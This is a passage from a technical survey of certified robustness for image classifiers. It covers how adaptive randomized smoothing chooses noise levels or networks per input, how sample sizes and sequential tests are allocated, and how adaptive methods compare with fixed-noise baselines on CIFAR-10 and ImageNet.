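The final certificate can be false only if at least one of the two bounds is false. The chance of this is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, whether or not the two errors are independent.

Suppose σ_e = 1.0 and 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for σ = 0.5. With α/2 = 0.0005, the lower bound is about 0.796, so R_s is 0.83. Suppose also that the label votes at σ = 0.5 match those in the introductory smoothing example, so R_c is 1.16 for "cat". The system then certifies "cat" up to a distance of 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1.16, "cat" would still win at σ = 0.5, but the selector might have switched to another noise level. To certify the full 1.16, the system would need about 88% of the noisy copies to vote for σ = 0.5.

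Splitting α costs very little. In this example, R_c would be 1.164 with the whole α = 0.001 and is 1.163 with half of it. Sun and colleagues list similar figures for σ = 1.0 and 100,000 samples:

| Observed share of votes | Radius with all of α | With half of α | With a fifth of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.290 | 2.288 | 2.285 |
| 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.826 |
| 0.6 | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.239 |

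The selector's own noise level matters much more. Since R_s cannot exceed about 3.8σ_e with 100,000 samples, a selector with σ_e = 0.25 would limit every image to a radius of about 0.95. Sun and colleagues therefore set σ_e to 1.0, the largest value on the list. This also helps fragile images, because the selector then needs only 62% of the votes to match a classifier radius of 0.3. But it has to recognise fragile images under noise that may hide the details that make them fragile.

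The guarantee doesn't require a record of earlier inputs, but every prediction has to estimate the selector's choice from random samples. If the selector's vote is close, two runs on the same image may choose different noise levels. A prediction procedure should therefore test whether the majorities for the selector's choice and the label are both statistically significant, and abstain if either is not.

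Certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples on one graphics processor, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing with the same kind of classifier. The 60% increase is the same for every image.

Sun and colleagues have also formalised all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These checks don't cover the code that draws the samples, counts the votes and passes σ_c to the classifier, so that code still needs the tests that apply to any adaptive method.

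### Training the selector and the classifier

The selector learns from the classifier's performance. For every training image, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius at each noise level on the list. They could train the selector to predict the best level, but some mistakes are worse than others, so they use soft labels, which divide the target between the noise levels. The target for level σᵢ is

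yᵢ = exp(R_c(x, σᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R_c(x, σⱼ)).

Their two example images show the effect. The last column follows from the formula.

| Image | Radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1.6, 0 | 0.14, 0.71, 0.14 |
| Second | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 |

A wrong choice for the first image loses the whole certificate, and the target gives much more weight to 0.5. For the second image, a wrong choice reduces the certified radius by only 0.1, and the target is nearly even.

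A selector can make good choices and still have a small radius if its votes are divided. Sun and colleagues therefore add a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the selector's scores on a single noisy copy and its average scores over several copies. The loss also includes a smaller penalty for average scores that favour no choice. It has more weight on images where the classifier's certified radius is larger, since a selector that is stable far beyond the classifier's radius brings no benefit. When noisy copies of an image lead to different choices, the weight can use the radius at the largest or smallest chosen σ. Using the largest puts more weight on stability and worked slightly better on CIFAR-10, while using the smallest worked slightly better on ImageNet.

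Sun and colleagues then adapt the classifier to the selector. For each training image, they obtain σ_c from the selector, add noise of that level, remove it with a diffusion model and train the classifier on the result. This trains the classifier on the combinations of image and noise that it will meet in use. One round is usually enough, although retraining the selector afterwards gave a further gain, mainly at medium radii. Like any other training, this does not affect the soundness of the certificate.

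Estimating the radii takes most of the computing time in training. For ImageNet, it took 128 graphics processors about 42 hours each, or 5,400 processor-hours, compared with about 500 for training the selector. Sun and colleagues reduced this time by using only 100 noisy copies per estimate. On CIFAR-10, using 10,000 copies hardly improved the results, and a selector trained on a fifth of the images did almost as well. They suggest starting with a small set of images and rough estimates, then adding images and refining the estimates until performance stops improving.

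The list of noise levels should also be short. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at every radius tested, probably because four options are harder to choose between and the votes are more divided.

### Routing among expert models

The proof allows a different classifier at each noise level. The selector can therefore choose the network and the noise level together, sending an image either to a network trained for σ = 0.25 or to one trained for σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues tested this with a weaker pair of expert networks and a stronger pair. The stronger pair gave better results, so the combined system did benefit from better experts.

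Adding or replacing an expert requires retraining only the selector, using the new expert's radii as targets. But the system can't do better on an image than the expert the selector chooses for it. The training recipe may also need adjusting. Giving extra weight to images whose best σ is rare helped with a single classifier but hurt with the strong experts, so Sun and colleagues removed the extra weighting.

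They also propose using a smoothed selector to choose among networks that a deterministic method such as IBP certifies. Smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius and IBP usually an ℓ∞ radius, so the selector's radius must be converted before the two are combined. An attacker who can change each of d values by up to r can move the image by up to r√d in the ℓ2 norm. The combined ℓ∞ radius is therefore the smaller of the chosen network's radius and R_s/√d, where R_s is the selector's ℓ2 radius. On CIFAR-10, a selector with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1/55, or 4.6/255, which is too small for a certificate at 8/255 however large the chosen network's radius is.

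### An accurate network and a robust one

Certified routing began with a choice between just two networks. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine an existing accurate network with a smaller certified one, without retraining the accurate network. If s(x) is 1 when the selector chooses the robust network and 0 otherwise, the system computes

F(x) = s(x) · F_robust(x) + (1 − s(x)) · F_accurate(x).

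A positive radius requires proving both that s stays at 1 throughout the ball and that the robust network keeps its label there. Müller and colleagues use deterministic certification, so there are no failure probabilities to add. An answer from the accurate network has no certificate, even if the selector's choice is very stable, because nobody has certified that network's label.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, apply randomized smoothing to the selector and the robust network, allowing each a failure probability of α/2. The accurate network runs without noise, so it can be much larger with little extra computation. If neither of the selector's choices has a clear majority, the system returns a label only when both networks predict it, with a radius of zero.

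Their preferred selector uses the entropy of the robust network's class scores instead of a separate network. This entropy is 0 when one class has the entire score and 1 when all classes have equal scores. A noisy copy counts as a vote for the robust network if its entropy is at most a threshold θ. Both votes use the same noise level, so the final radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the smaller of the two lower bounds.

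A designer can try many values of θ to trade accuracy against robustness without running the networks again. But the deployed system must use a single θ for all images, because a rule that picked θ for each image to enlarge its radius would be another selector, with no certificate.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the system provably chose the robust network for 45% of the test images, and provably kept that choice out to a distance of 1.0 for 32%. Most answers therefore came from a network that offers no protection against attack. The high clean accuracy and substantial certified accuracy of such a system come partly from different images, so a user should receive the radius along with the label.

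### A cascade from large to small noise

A system can also use the classifier's votes to choose σ. The cascade in Jeong and Shin's *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) starts with the largest noise level. If one label's share of the votes exceeds a threshold p₀, usually 0.5, the cascade stops and returns that label. Otherwise it tries the next smaller level, and it abstains if no label exceeds the threshold at any level.

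Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k with the label "cat". Two things must then hold at every point within the certified radius:

- At σ_k, the share of "cat" stays above p₀.
- At every larger noise level, no other label rises above p₀.

The cascade doesn't have to stop at the same noise level σ throughout the ball. If a larger noise level also starts to return "cat", the final answer is still "cat".

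Both conditions follow from the fact that, under smoothing with any fixed σ, σΦ⁻¹(p) for a label with share p changes by at most the distance the input moves. With p₀ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore the smallest of σ_kΦ⁻¹(p) and the values of σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − q) for each larger level σ′ and each label other than "cat". Here p is the lower bound on the share of "cat" at σ_k, and q is the upper bound on the other label's share at σ′.

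The larger levels can dominate the result. Consider the following image, with the shares taken as exact:

| Noise level | Cat | Dog | Cat's radius with this σ everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 35% | 40% | none |

At σ = 1.0, no label has more than half the votes, so the cascade moves on and stops at σ = 0.5. A perturbation of size Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.25 could raise the share of "dog" at σ = 1.0 to one half, and the cascade would then return "dog", so the certified radius is 0.25 instead of 0.94. If "dog" had only 10% at σ = 1.0 and many other labels shared the rest, the limit from that level would be 1.28, and the image would keep its radius of 0.94. A cascade therefore works best when a classifier that can't recognise an image spreads its votes across many labels.

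Alfarra and colleagues used the σ that gave the largest radius, but without a valid certificate. Jeong and Shin also provide one for a version of this rule that chooses from a fixed list of noise levels. It gives every label a score of σΦ⁻¹(p) at each level and returns the label with the highest score at any level. Moving the input by some distance changes each label's best score by at most that distance, so the certified radius is half the difference between the winner's best score and the runner-up's. For the image above, the best scores are 0.94 for "cat" and −0.25 for "dog", which gives a radius of 0.60. This is more than the cascade's radius but well below the 0.94 that the uncorrected rule would report. The method also has to run a full vote at every noise level, which is why Jeong and Shin prefer the cascade.

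Dual Randomized Smoothing could certify the same image up to a radius of 0.94, because it does not use the votes at σ = 1.0. To do so, its selector would have to choose σ = 0.5 on at least 83% of the noisy copies.

Three details can make a cascade's certificates wrong or less certain than they appear:

- **The threshold.** The radius formula in the main theorem is correct only for p₀ = 0.5. With a higher threshold, "cat" must stay above p₀, and the first term becomes σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)), as the appendix states. At σ = 1.0, p = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.7, the correct radius is 0.15, while the simple formula gives 0.67.
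- **The failure probability.** Jeong and Shin divide α by the number of levels tried so far. With three levels, this means α, α/2 and α/3, which together guarantee only a failure probability of 1.83α. Using α/3 at every level from the start keeps the total at α.
- **The upper bounds.** At the larger noise levels, the cascade needs upper bounds for all labels at once. Jeong and Shin use Goodman intervals, which rely on a large-sample approximation. Exact bounds, with α divided among the labels as well, would avoid the approximation.

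### Two noisy looks with one noise budget

A selector that receives only a noisy copy of the image needs no certificate of its own, because it counts as part of the base classifier. Certification becomes harder when the system uses the selector's choice to draw a second noisy copy, because two copies contain more information about the image than one does.

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues account for this with differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. If the two looks use noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, they together reveal as much as a single look with noise σ, where

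1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

This remains true when the second step's input depends on the result of the first. To certify an image, one repeats the two-step procedure many times, counts the final labels and applies the usual formula with this σ. Only the final vote needs a certificate, and the intermediate choice may differ between repetitions. But the noise budget for each step must be fixed in advance. Lyu and colleagues split the budget equally, so σ₁ = σ₂ = √2 · σ. For a total of σ = 0.5, each step has noise of 0.71.

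In the first step, a network turns a noisy copy of the image into a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1, to find the relevant part of the image. The second step multiplies the clean image by the mask and then adds noise. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

The benefit comes from bounding the attack in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who can change each of d values by r can move the whole image by r√d in the ℓ2 norm, but the masked image by only r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The second look therefore needs only ‖w‖/√d times as much noise as the whole image would to hide the attacker's change equally well.

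If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values at full weight and removes the rest, ‖w‖/√d is 1/2, and the noise in the second look falls from 1.41σ to 0.71σ. Averaging with the first look reduces the noise in the kept values to about 0.63σ, compared with σ under standard smoothing at the same guarantee. The removed values keep the first look's noise of 1.41σ, which does little harm if they show only background. If the mask removes nothing, the average has noise of exactly σ, so the split adds no noise.

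This gain doesn't extend to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can put all of the change into the pixels that the mask keeps, so masking doesn't reduce the largest possible change, and the noise can't be reduced either. The composition theorem still holds for ℓ2 radii, but a designer would need some other way to benefit from the second look.

### Where certified choices lose radius

Certifying the choice makes the radius valid but can also make it much smaller than the classifier alone would allow. This is clearest for an image near a switching point, where the selector changes noise level. If that point is 0.1 away, R_s is at most 0.1, even if the classifier would return the same label on both sides with a radius of 0.9.

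Such losses can be found by computing R_s − R_c for every test image, where a negative value means that the selector limits the radius. Sun and colleagues plot the distribution of this difference and find that soft labels reduce the share of negative values, while the consistency loss reduces it much further. For a system with an accurate and a robust network, the corresponding check is to measure, at each radius, the share of images for which the selector provably keeps choosing the robust network. In the ImageNet example above, this share falls from 45% at radius 0 to 32% at radius 1.0, a difference of 13 percentage points that represents choices too unstable to support a certificate at 1.0.

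More computation can recover part of the loss. If the selector provably chooses a noise level of either 0.25 or 0.5 throughout a ball, and the label is provably "cat" throughout it at both levels, then the answer is "cat" wherever the selector switches. The certified radius is the smallest of the selector's radius and the two label radii. This requires a second label certificate, and the failure probability must cover all three bounds.

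A selector can also make a stable but wrong choice. To detect this, one can certify each test image at every noise level on the list and subtract the radius at the chosen level from the largest radius. Wrong labels should count as a radius of zero, since otherwise a confidently wrong answer at σ = 1.0 could look like the best option. The share of images with a difference of zero is the selector's accuracy, but the size of the differences matters more than how many there are. With soft labels, the selector of Sun and colleagues chose the best σ less often, but fewer images lost a large part of their radius, and certified accuracy improved at almost every radius.

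Both kinds of loss can outweigh the benefit of adapting. With a classifier that had not been adapted to the selector, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than a constant σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5. A perfectly stable selector that always chose the best σ would have done at least as well as any constant σ on its list, apart from a tiny loss from splitting α. The shortfall must therefore come from the selector, and the two differences show whether to improve its choices or its stability.

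In a cascade, the usual problem is stopping too early, because the largest σ that yields a certificate is often not the one with the largest radius. Suppose "cat" receives 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and 99.9% at σ = 0.25. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 and certifies a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.25 would have given 0.77. Certifying test images at all noise levels also reveals this problem, since it shows whether the cascade stops at the best level. Raising p₀ to 0.6 would make the cascade continue here, but it would also shrink the radius of every image that passes the higher threshold.

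The label at the largest σ may be wrong. Jeong and Shin therefore divide errors by whether the winning share exceeds p₀. With a constant σ of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, 43.8% of the test images were errors with a share below the threshold and 7.6% were errors above it. The cascade reduced the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%, because each additional level gives a wrong label another chance to win a majority. A smaller σ cannot correct the errors above the threshold, since the cascade has already stopped.

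Jeong and Shin reduce confident errors by retraining the diffusion model that removes the noise. When two noisy copies of a training image lead to the same wrong label, an additional loss pushes their predictions apart. A mistaken classifier is then more likely to split its votes and let the cascade continue. This lowered the share of confident errors from 14.5% to 11.4%. The average certified radius also fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.566, so the change would look harmful if judged by that average alone.

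## Spending more or less computation on each input

Choosing a noise level or a network for each input changes the classifier, so the choice needs its own certificate. The number of noisy copies, n, can vary without one because the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest true share of votes, and that share doesn't depend on how many votes the system counts. A system can use 100 copies for one image and 100,000 for a nearby one, and both certificates describe the same classifier. The only new risk is that a sample size that depends on the votes can raise the failure probability α.

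The possible savings are large. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies of each takes one graphics processor over 1,500 hours.

### Which inputs gain from more samples

The table shows certified radii for two inputs at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The winning label's true vote share is 0.6 for one input and 0.9999 for the other, and its observed vote count is the expected count rounded to the nearest whole number.

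| Noisy copies | Radius, p = 0.6 | Radius, p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 3.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 3.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 3.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 3.72 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies adds 0.03 to the first radius and 0.38 to the second. At 100,000 copies, the confidence bound is almost 0.005 below the true share for the first input and only 0.00014 below it for the second. But Φ⁻¹ rises so steeply near 1 that the smaller gap lowers the second radius by 0.23, while the larger gap lowers the first by 0.01. If the goal is larger radii, extra copies should therefore go to the robust inputs.

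Fragile inputs gain more from a better classifier than from more noisy copies. In one example from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), averaging the scores of 50 networks raised an image's expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network raised it by 28%. Running many networks takes a lot of computation, so the paper's method skips the last five of ten networks when the first five agree on a noisy copy. This rule depends only on the noisy copy, so it is part of the base classifier and needs no separate proof.

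### Input-specific sampling

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose n from a quick estimate of p and a loss of radius that the user is willing to accept:

1. Before seeing any input, compute for each possible p the smallest n whose expected radius is within the tolerated loss of the radius at 100,000 copies.
2. For a new input, run a pilot of 1,000 copies and compute a confidence interval for p.
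3. Look up n for both ends of the interval and take the larger value.
4. Draw copies until the total reaches n, then compute the radius.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and a tolerated loss of 0.05, the rule assigns about 1,300 copies if the label wins 600 of the 1,000 pilot votes, and about 67,000 if it wins all 1,000.

On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, this cut certification time from 962 minutes to 250. The table compares this approach with using the same reduced number of copies for every image.

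| | Input-specific | Same n for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies | 25,987 | 26,000 |
| Average certified radius | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| Largest loss of radius | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 3.5 | 13.4% | 0% |

The improvement comes from the most robust images. With 26,000 copies, no radius can exceed about 3.46, which is why the last row contains a zero. Fragile images do slightly worse, because a loss of 0.05 can use up most of a small radius. Chen and colleagues also offer a version that limits the loss to a percentage of each radius. This spreads the loss more evenly but saves less time. With a limit of 5%, the average rises to about 32,500 copies.

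The published algorithm counts the pilot votes again in the final bound, although they have already determined the label and the sample size, so the stated α is no longer guaranteed. Discarding the pilot votes and drawing n fresh copies fixes this but requires 1,000 extra copies per image.

### Stopping once a target radius is settled

Often only one radius r matters, such as the attacker's budget. Certification then only requires showing that p exceeds Φ(r/σ), which takes only a few votes for most inputs. With r = σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.841, and 40 unanimous votes are enough at α = 0.001 if the tester chose that number in advance. Only inputs with p close to the threshold now need many samples.

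Recomputing the usual bound as votes come in, and stopping as soon as it passes the threshold, would break the guarantee. Four checks, each with fresh samples and α = 0.001, can raise the failure probability to about 0.4%. If an input is exactly at the threshold, a tester who checks after every vote and keeps sampling until the bound passes is certain to certify it at some point, because chance fluctuations will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. For the same reason, a tester who has used all of α on 100,000 copies can't draw more and test again.

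*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* avoids the error by fixing four stages in advance. The stages use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies, and each has an allowed failure probability of α/4. After each stage, the procedure certifies r if the lower bound on p is high enough, gives up if an upper bound shows that success is unlikely, and otherwise continues. Giving up wrongly can lose a valid certificate but cannot produce a false one. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the smaller failure probability allowed at each stage.

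On CIFAR-10 at σ = r = 0.25, with a network trained on noisy images, the stages settled these shares of the images:

| Stage | Copies | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 120,000 | 3.0% |

The procedure used about a twentieth of the usual number of copies, and roughly three quarters of those went to the 3% of images that reached the last stage.

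Confidence sequences hold at all sample sizes at once, so the votes can be checked many more times during sampling. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* describes two. The first updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ copies. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling continues. The resulting radius is somewhat smaller. With 65,536 unanimous votes, it is 3.55σ, compared with 3.71σ from the ordinary bound.

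The second method uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p. If p is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. The method can therefore rule out a value of p as soon as the money has grown that much. To decide whether a radius of 0.5 could be certified on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, this method needed 531 copies per image on average, compared with 1,976 for the four-stage procedure. At radius 2, it needed 2,130 on average, compared with 4,623.

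A test that stops early proves only the target radius. An image certified at 0.5 after a few dozen votes might have a radius of 1.5, so these results can't be used to compute an average certified radius.

### Predicting the radius with a surrogate model

RRISE, published in June 2026, needs no noisy copies when a new image arrives. Park and colleagues first count the base classifier's votes on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. A second network, the surrogate, then learns to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its final part. Because the surrogate may overestimate the winning share, a calibration step follows:

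1. For each image in a separate calibration set, record the surrogate's highest predicted share, q, and use noisy copies to compute a lower bound on the true share of that label.
2. Subtract the lower bound from q to measure the overestimate.
3. Choose an offset δ that covers a set proportion of these overestimates.
4. For a new image, report the surrogate's label with radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), provided that q − δ exceeds 1/2.

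On four image collections, Park and colleagues report certified accuracies at radius 0 within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, their method reaches 70.3% and standard smoothing reaches 70.9%. Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 takes about 500 million passes through the network, so it saves computation overall only after about 50,000 new images compared with standard smoothing. Compared with adaptive sampling that averages 2,400 to 2,800 copies, that threshold rises to between 180,000 and 210,000 images. It would exceed 900,000 if only one radius matters and a sequential test needs about 531 copies.

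These accuracies are based on an allowed failure probability of 25% for both methods, instead of the usual 0.1%. A lower failure probability requires a much larger offset. Setting q = 1 in the radius formula gives the last column of the table.

| Dataset | δ at 25% | δ at 1% | Largest possible radius at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
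| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | none |

On CIFAR-100, no image can receive a positive radius at the 1% level, yet the reported certified accuracy at radius 0 is 33.9% at every level. That number therefore seems to be the share of images that the surrogate classifies correctly, whether or not they receive a certificate.

The remaining guarantee is also weaker than a smoothing certificate because it is an average over clean images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. It doesn't limit the failure probability for any particular image or the error rate among the images that receive a radius. At the 25% level, if 40 of 100 images receive a radius, the theorem allows 25 of those 40 radii to be false.

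The certified ball also applies to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system answers with the surrogate. If an attacker submits x + δ′, with δ′ within the reported radius, the surrogate may change its label even when the smoothed classifier does not. The calibration does not cover the altered image. A user who wants the protection has to use the smoothed classifier for the prediction, which again requires classifying some noisy copies.

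Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also accept an average guarantee but extend it to perturbed inputs. They calibrate a quick test so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all future inputs are false approvals, meaning that the test approves an input although an attack has changed its label. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, with that share set to 5%, the test approved 56% of images using one noisy copy, plus 50 to choose the label. Standard smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 copies. Running the full certificate only on the images that the quick test rejected raised the total to 72%, with an average of 829 copies per image. Only the images that pass the full certificate have an individual guarantee.

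Another shortcut replaces the network's votes with samples from an approximate distribution. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network by a linear function around the input and use it to derive an approximate distribution of the class probabilities. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their confidence bound accounts only for the error from sampling this distribution, not for the difference between the distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, whereas noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image.

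### Why a verifier's timeout is not evidence of fragility

Exact verifiers also adapt their computation to each input, but they have no failure probability α to control. A common approach is branch and bound. The verifier first computes quick bounds, and if these don't show whether the input is robust, it splits the problem into smaller cases with tighter bounds. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

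For the two-neuron network from the introduction to IBP, verification takes more work as ε approaches the true robust radius, which is 0.2 at the input (0.6, 0.2). IBP alone proves robustness only for ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.15, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces is enough, because A's lower bound then exceeds B's upper bound in every piece. The same method needs 20 pieces at ε = 0.19 and 200 at ε = 0.199. A verifier with time for only 100 pieces would time out at ε = 0.199, although the network is robust there.

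A timeout shows only that the question was too hard for that verifier in the time allowed. Counting timeouts as failures is safe when reporting certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. But a selector trained to treat inputs that time out as fragile would partly learn which inputs are hard to verify. Results also depend on the hardware, so the organizers of the annual verification competition run all tools on standard machines, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

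### Allocating a fixed computing budget

If the goal is a high average radius, one can run a pilot on every input, find the tolerated loss at which the assigned sample sizes add up to the remaining budget, and certify with fresh copies. If the goal is to certify as many inputs as possible at one radius r, the following procedure works better:

1. Fix the classifier, σ, r, α and the sizes of the stages before looking at any votes. With four stages, allow each a failure probability of α/4.
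2. Choose each input's label from 100 separate copies.
3. Run the first stage on every input, and set aside those for which the bounds prove r or make it very unlikely.
4. Run the next stage on the undecided inputs, starting with those whose vote share is furthest above Φ(r/σ), since they are the most likely to succeed. This order doesn't affect soundness, because α already covers all four stages for every input.
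5. Repeat until no inputs or no copies remain.
6. Report the inputs still open as undecided, separately from those that the bounds ruled out. Both count as uncertified at r.

Suppose the budget is 20 million copies for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the images behave like those in the four-stage experiment. Choosing the labels and running the first three stages takes about 13 million copies and settles 97% of the images. The remaining 7 million copies are enough to run the last stage on fewer than 60 of the 300 images left. Giving every image 2,000 copies would also use the whole budget, but it would leave more images undecided. About 860 images need more than the second stage's 1,000 copies, and most of those need far more than 2,000.

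## Testing whether adaptation beats one fixed setting

Varying the number of noisy copies mainly saves time. Varying the noise level σ may let a classifier certify some images that a fixed σ would miss, but may also make it miss others that a fixed σ would certify. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends heavily on which fixed classifier is used for comparison.

### What the comparison should hold constant

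Ideally, only the rule for choosing σ differs between the two systems. They should then share:

- the base network and, if there is one, the diffusion model that removes the noise
- the amount of fine-tuning, with the fixed classifier tuned at its own σ
- the number of noisy copies and the total failure probability α
- the test images, and the number of settings tried on separate validation images.

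The effect of fine-tuning is easy to overlook. If the adaptive system is fine-tuned and the fixed one is not, gains from fine-tuning would be mistaken for gains from adaptation. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual fixed-σ baseline, which cleans each noisy copy with a ready-made diffusion model and then applies a ready-made classifier. Fine-tuning that classifier raised the paper's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.0% to 65.5% at radius 0.5 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at radius 1.0. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned a different classifier at a fixed σ of 0.5 and gained 2.1 and 1.4 points at the same radii.

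A control that copies everything except the adaptive step can be even more informative. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and uses a diffusion model to build an image in 20 steps, steering the early steps towards the image to be classified. Extending the privacy argument of Lyu and colleagues to many steps gives the usual certificate for a chosen total σ. At σ = 1.5, with five votes for each noise draw, the method certified 46.8% of 250 ImageNet images at radius 0. Removing the noise in a single step certified 38.4%. DensePure, an earlier method that also uses many steps and five votes but no steering, certified 45.6%. The adaptive method therefore gained 8.4 points over single-step denoising, but only 1.2 points, or three images, over DensePure, its closest non-adaptive counterpart.

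The fixed noise levels also need to include the average level of the varying noise. When Súkeník and colleagues compared their varying noise with constant noise at that level, the gain in certified accuracy disappeared.

### One fixed σ, or the best σ for each radius

One can compare an adaptive system with each fixed σ in turn. In each comparison, someone could deploy either classifier, and the adaptive one wins outright only if it does at least as well at every radius.

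The other common baseline, called the envelope, takes the result of the best fixed σ at each radius, so it combines several classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues, the envelope's accuracy is 86.6% at radius 0, using σ = 0.25, and 7.3% at radius 1.75, using σ = 1.0. No fixed classifier achieves both. The classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies no inputs at radius 1.75, and the one with σ = 1.0 has an accuracy of only 48.0% at radius 0. Jeong and Shin therefore consider it misleading to compare the envelope with a single classifier.

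The envelope is still the right baseline for a developer who knows the attacker's budget in advance. If the budget is 0.5, the developer can deploy the classifier with the σ that works best at 0.5. An adaptive system that falls below the envelope at this radius is the worse choice, however well it does at other radii. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* recommends the envelope for this situation and notes that research on deterministic certified training already reports results this way. If one classifier must face attackers of different or unknown strength, the comparison with each single σ matters more.

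### Dual Randomized Smoothing against fixed noise

The table applies both tests to Dual Randomized Smoothing on CIFAR-10. It gives certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per vote and a total α of 0.001. The adaptive system chooses among the three fixed levels in the table. The fixed classifiers are untuned. For the last column, Sun and colleagues reran Jeong and Shin's cascade with its fine-tuned diffusion model.

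| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Adaptive, untuned | Adaptive, tuned | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.9 | 62.2 | 39.9 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| 0.75 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
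| 1.5 | 0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The tuned adaptive system beats σ = 1.0 at every radius. It trails σ = 0.5 by one to three points up to radius 1.25 and beats it from 1.5 onwards. It trails σ = 0.25 by 10 to 15 points up to radius 0.5, matches it at 0.75 and beats it after that. It exceeds the envelope only from radius 1.5 onwards, by about one point.

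Even that small lead may come from the fine-tuning, since without fine-tuning the adaptive system is below the envelope at every radius in the table. Jeong and Shin found that fine-tuning the diffusion model raised the certified accuracy of a fixed σ = 1.0 classifier from 11.8% to 16.1% at radius 1.5 and from 6.4% to 8.8% at radius 2.0. If Sun and colleagues' fixed classifier gained half as much, it would match or overtake the adaptive system at both radii.

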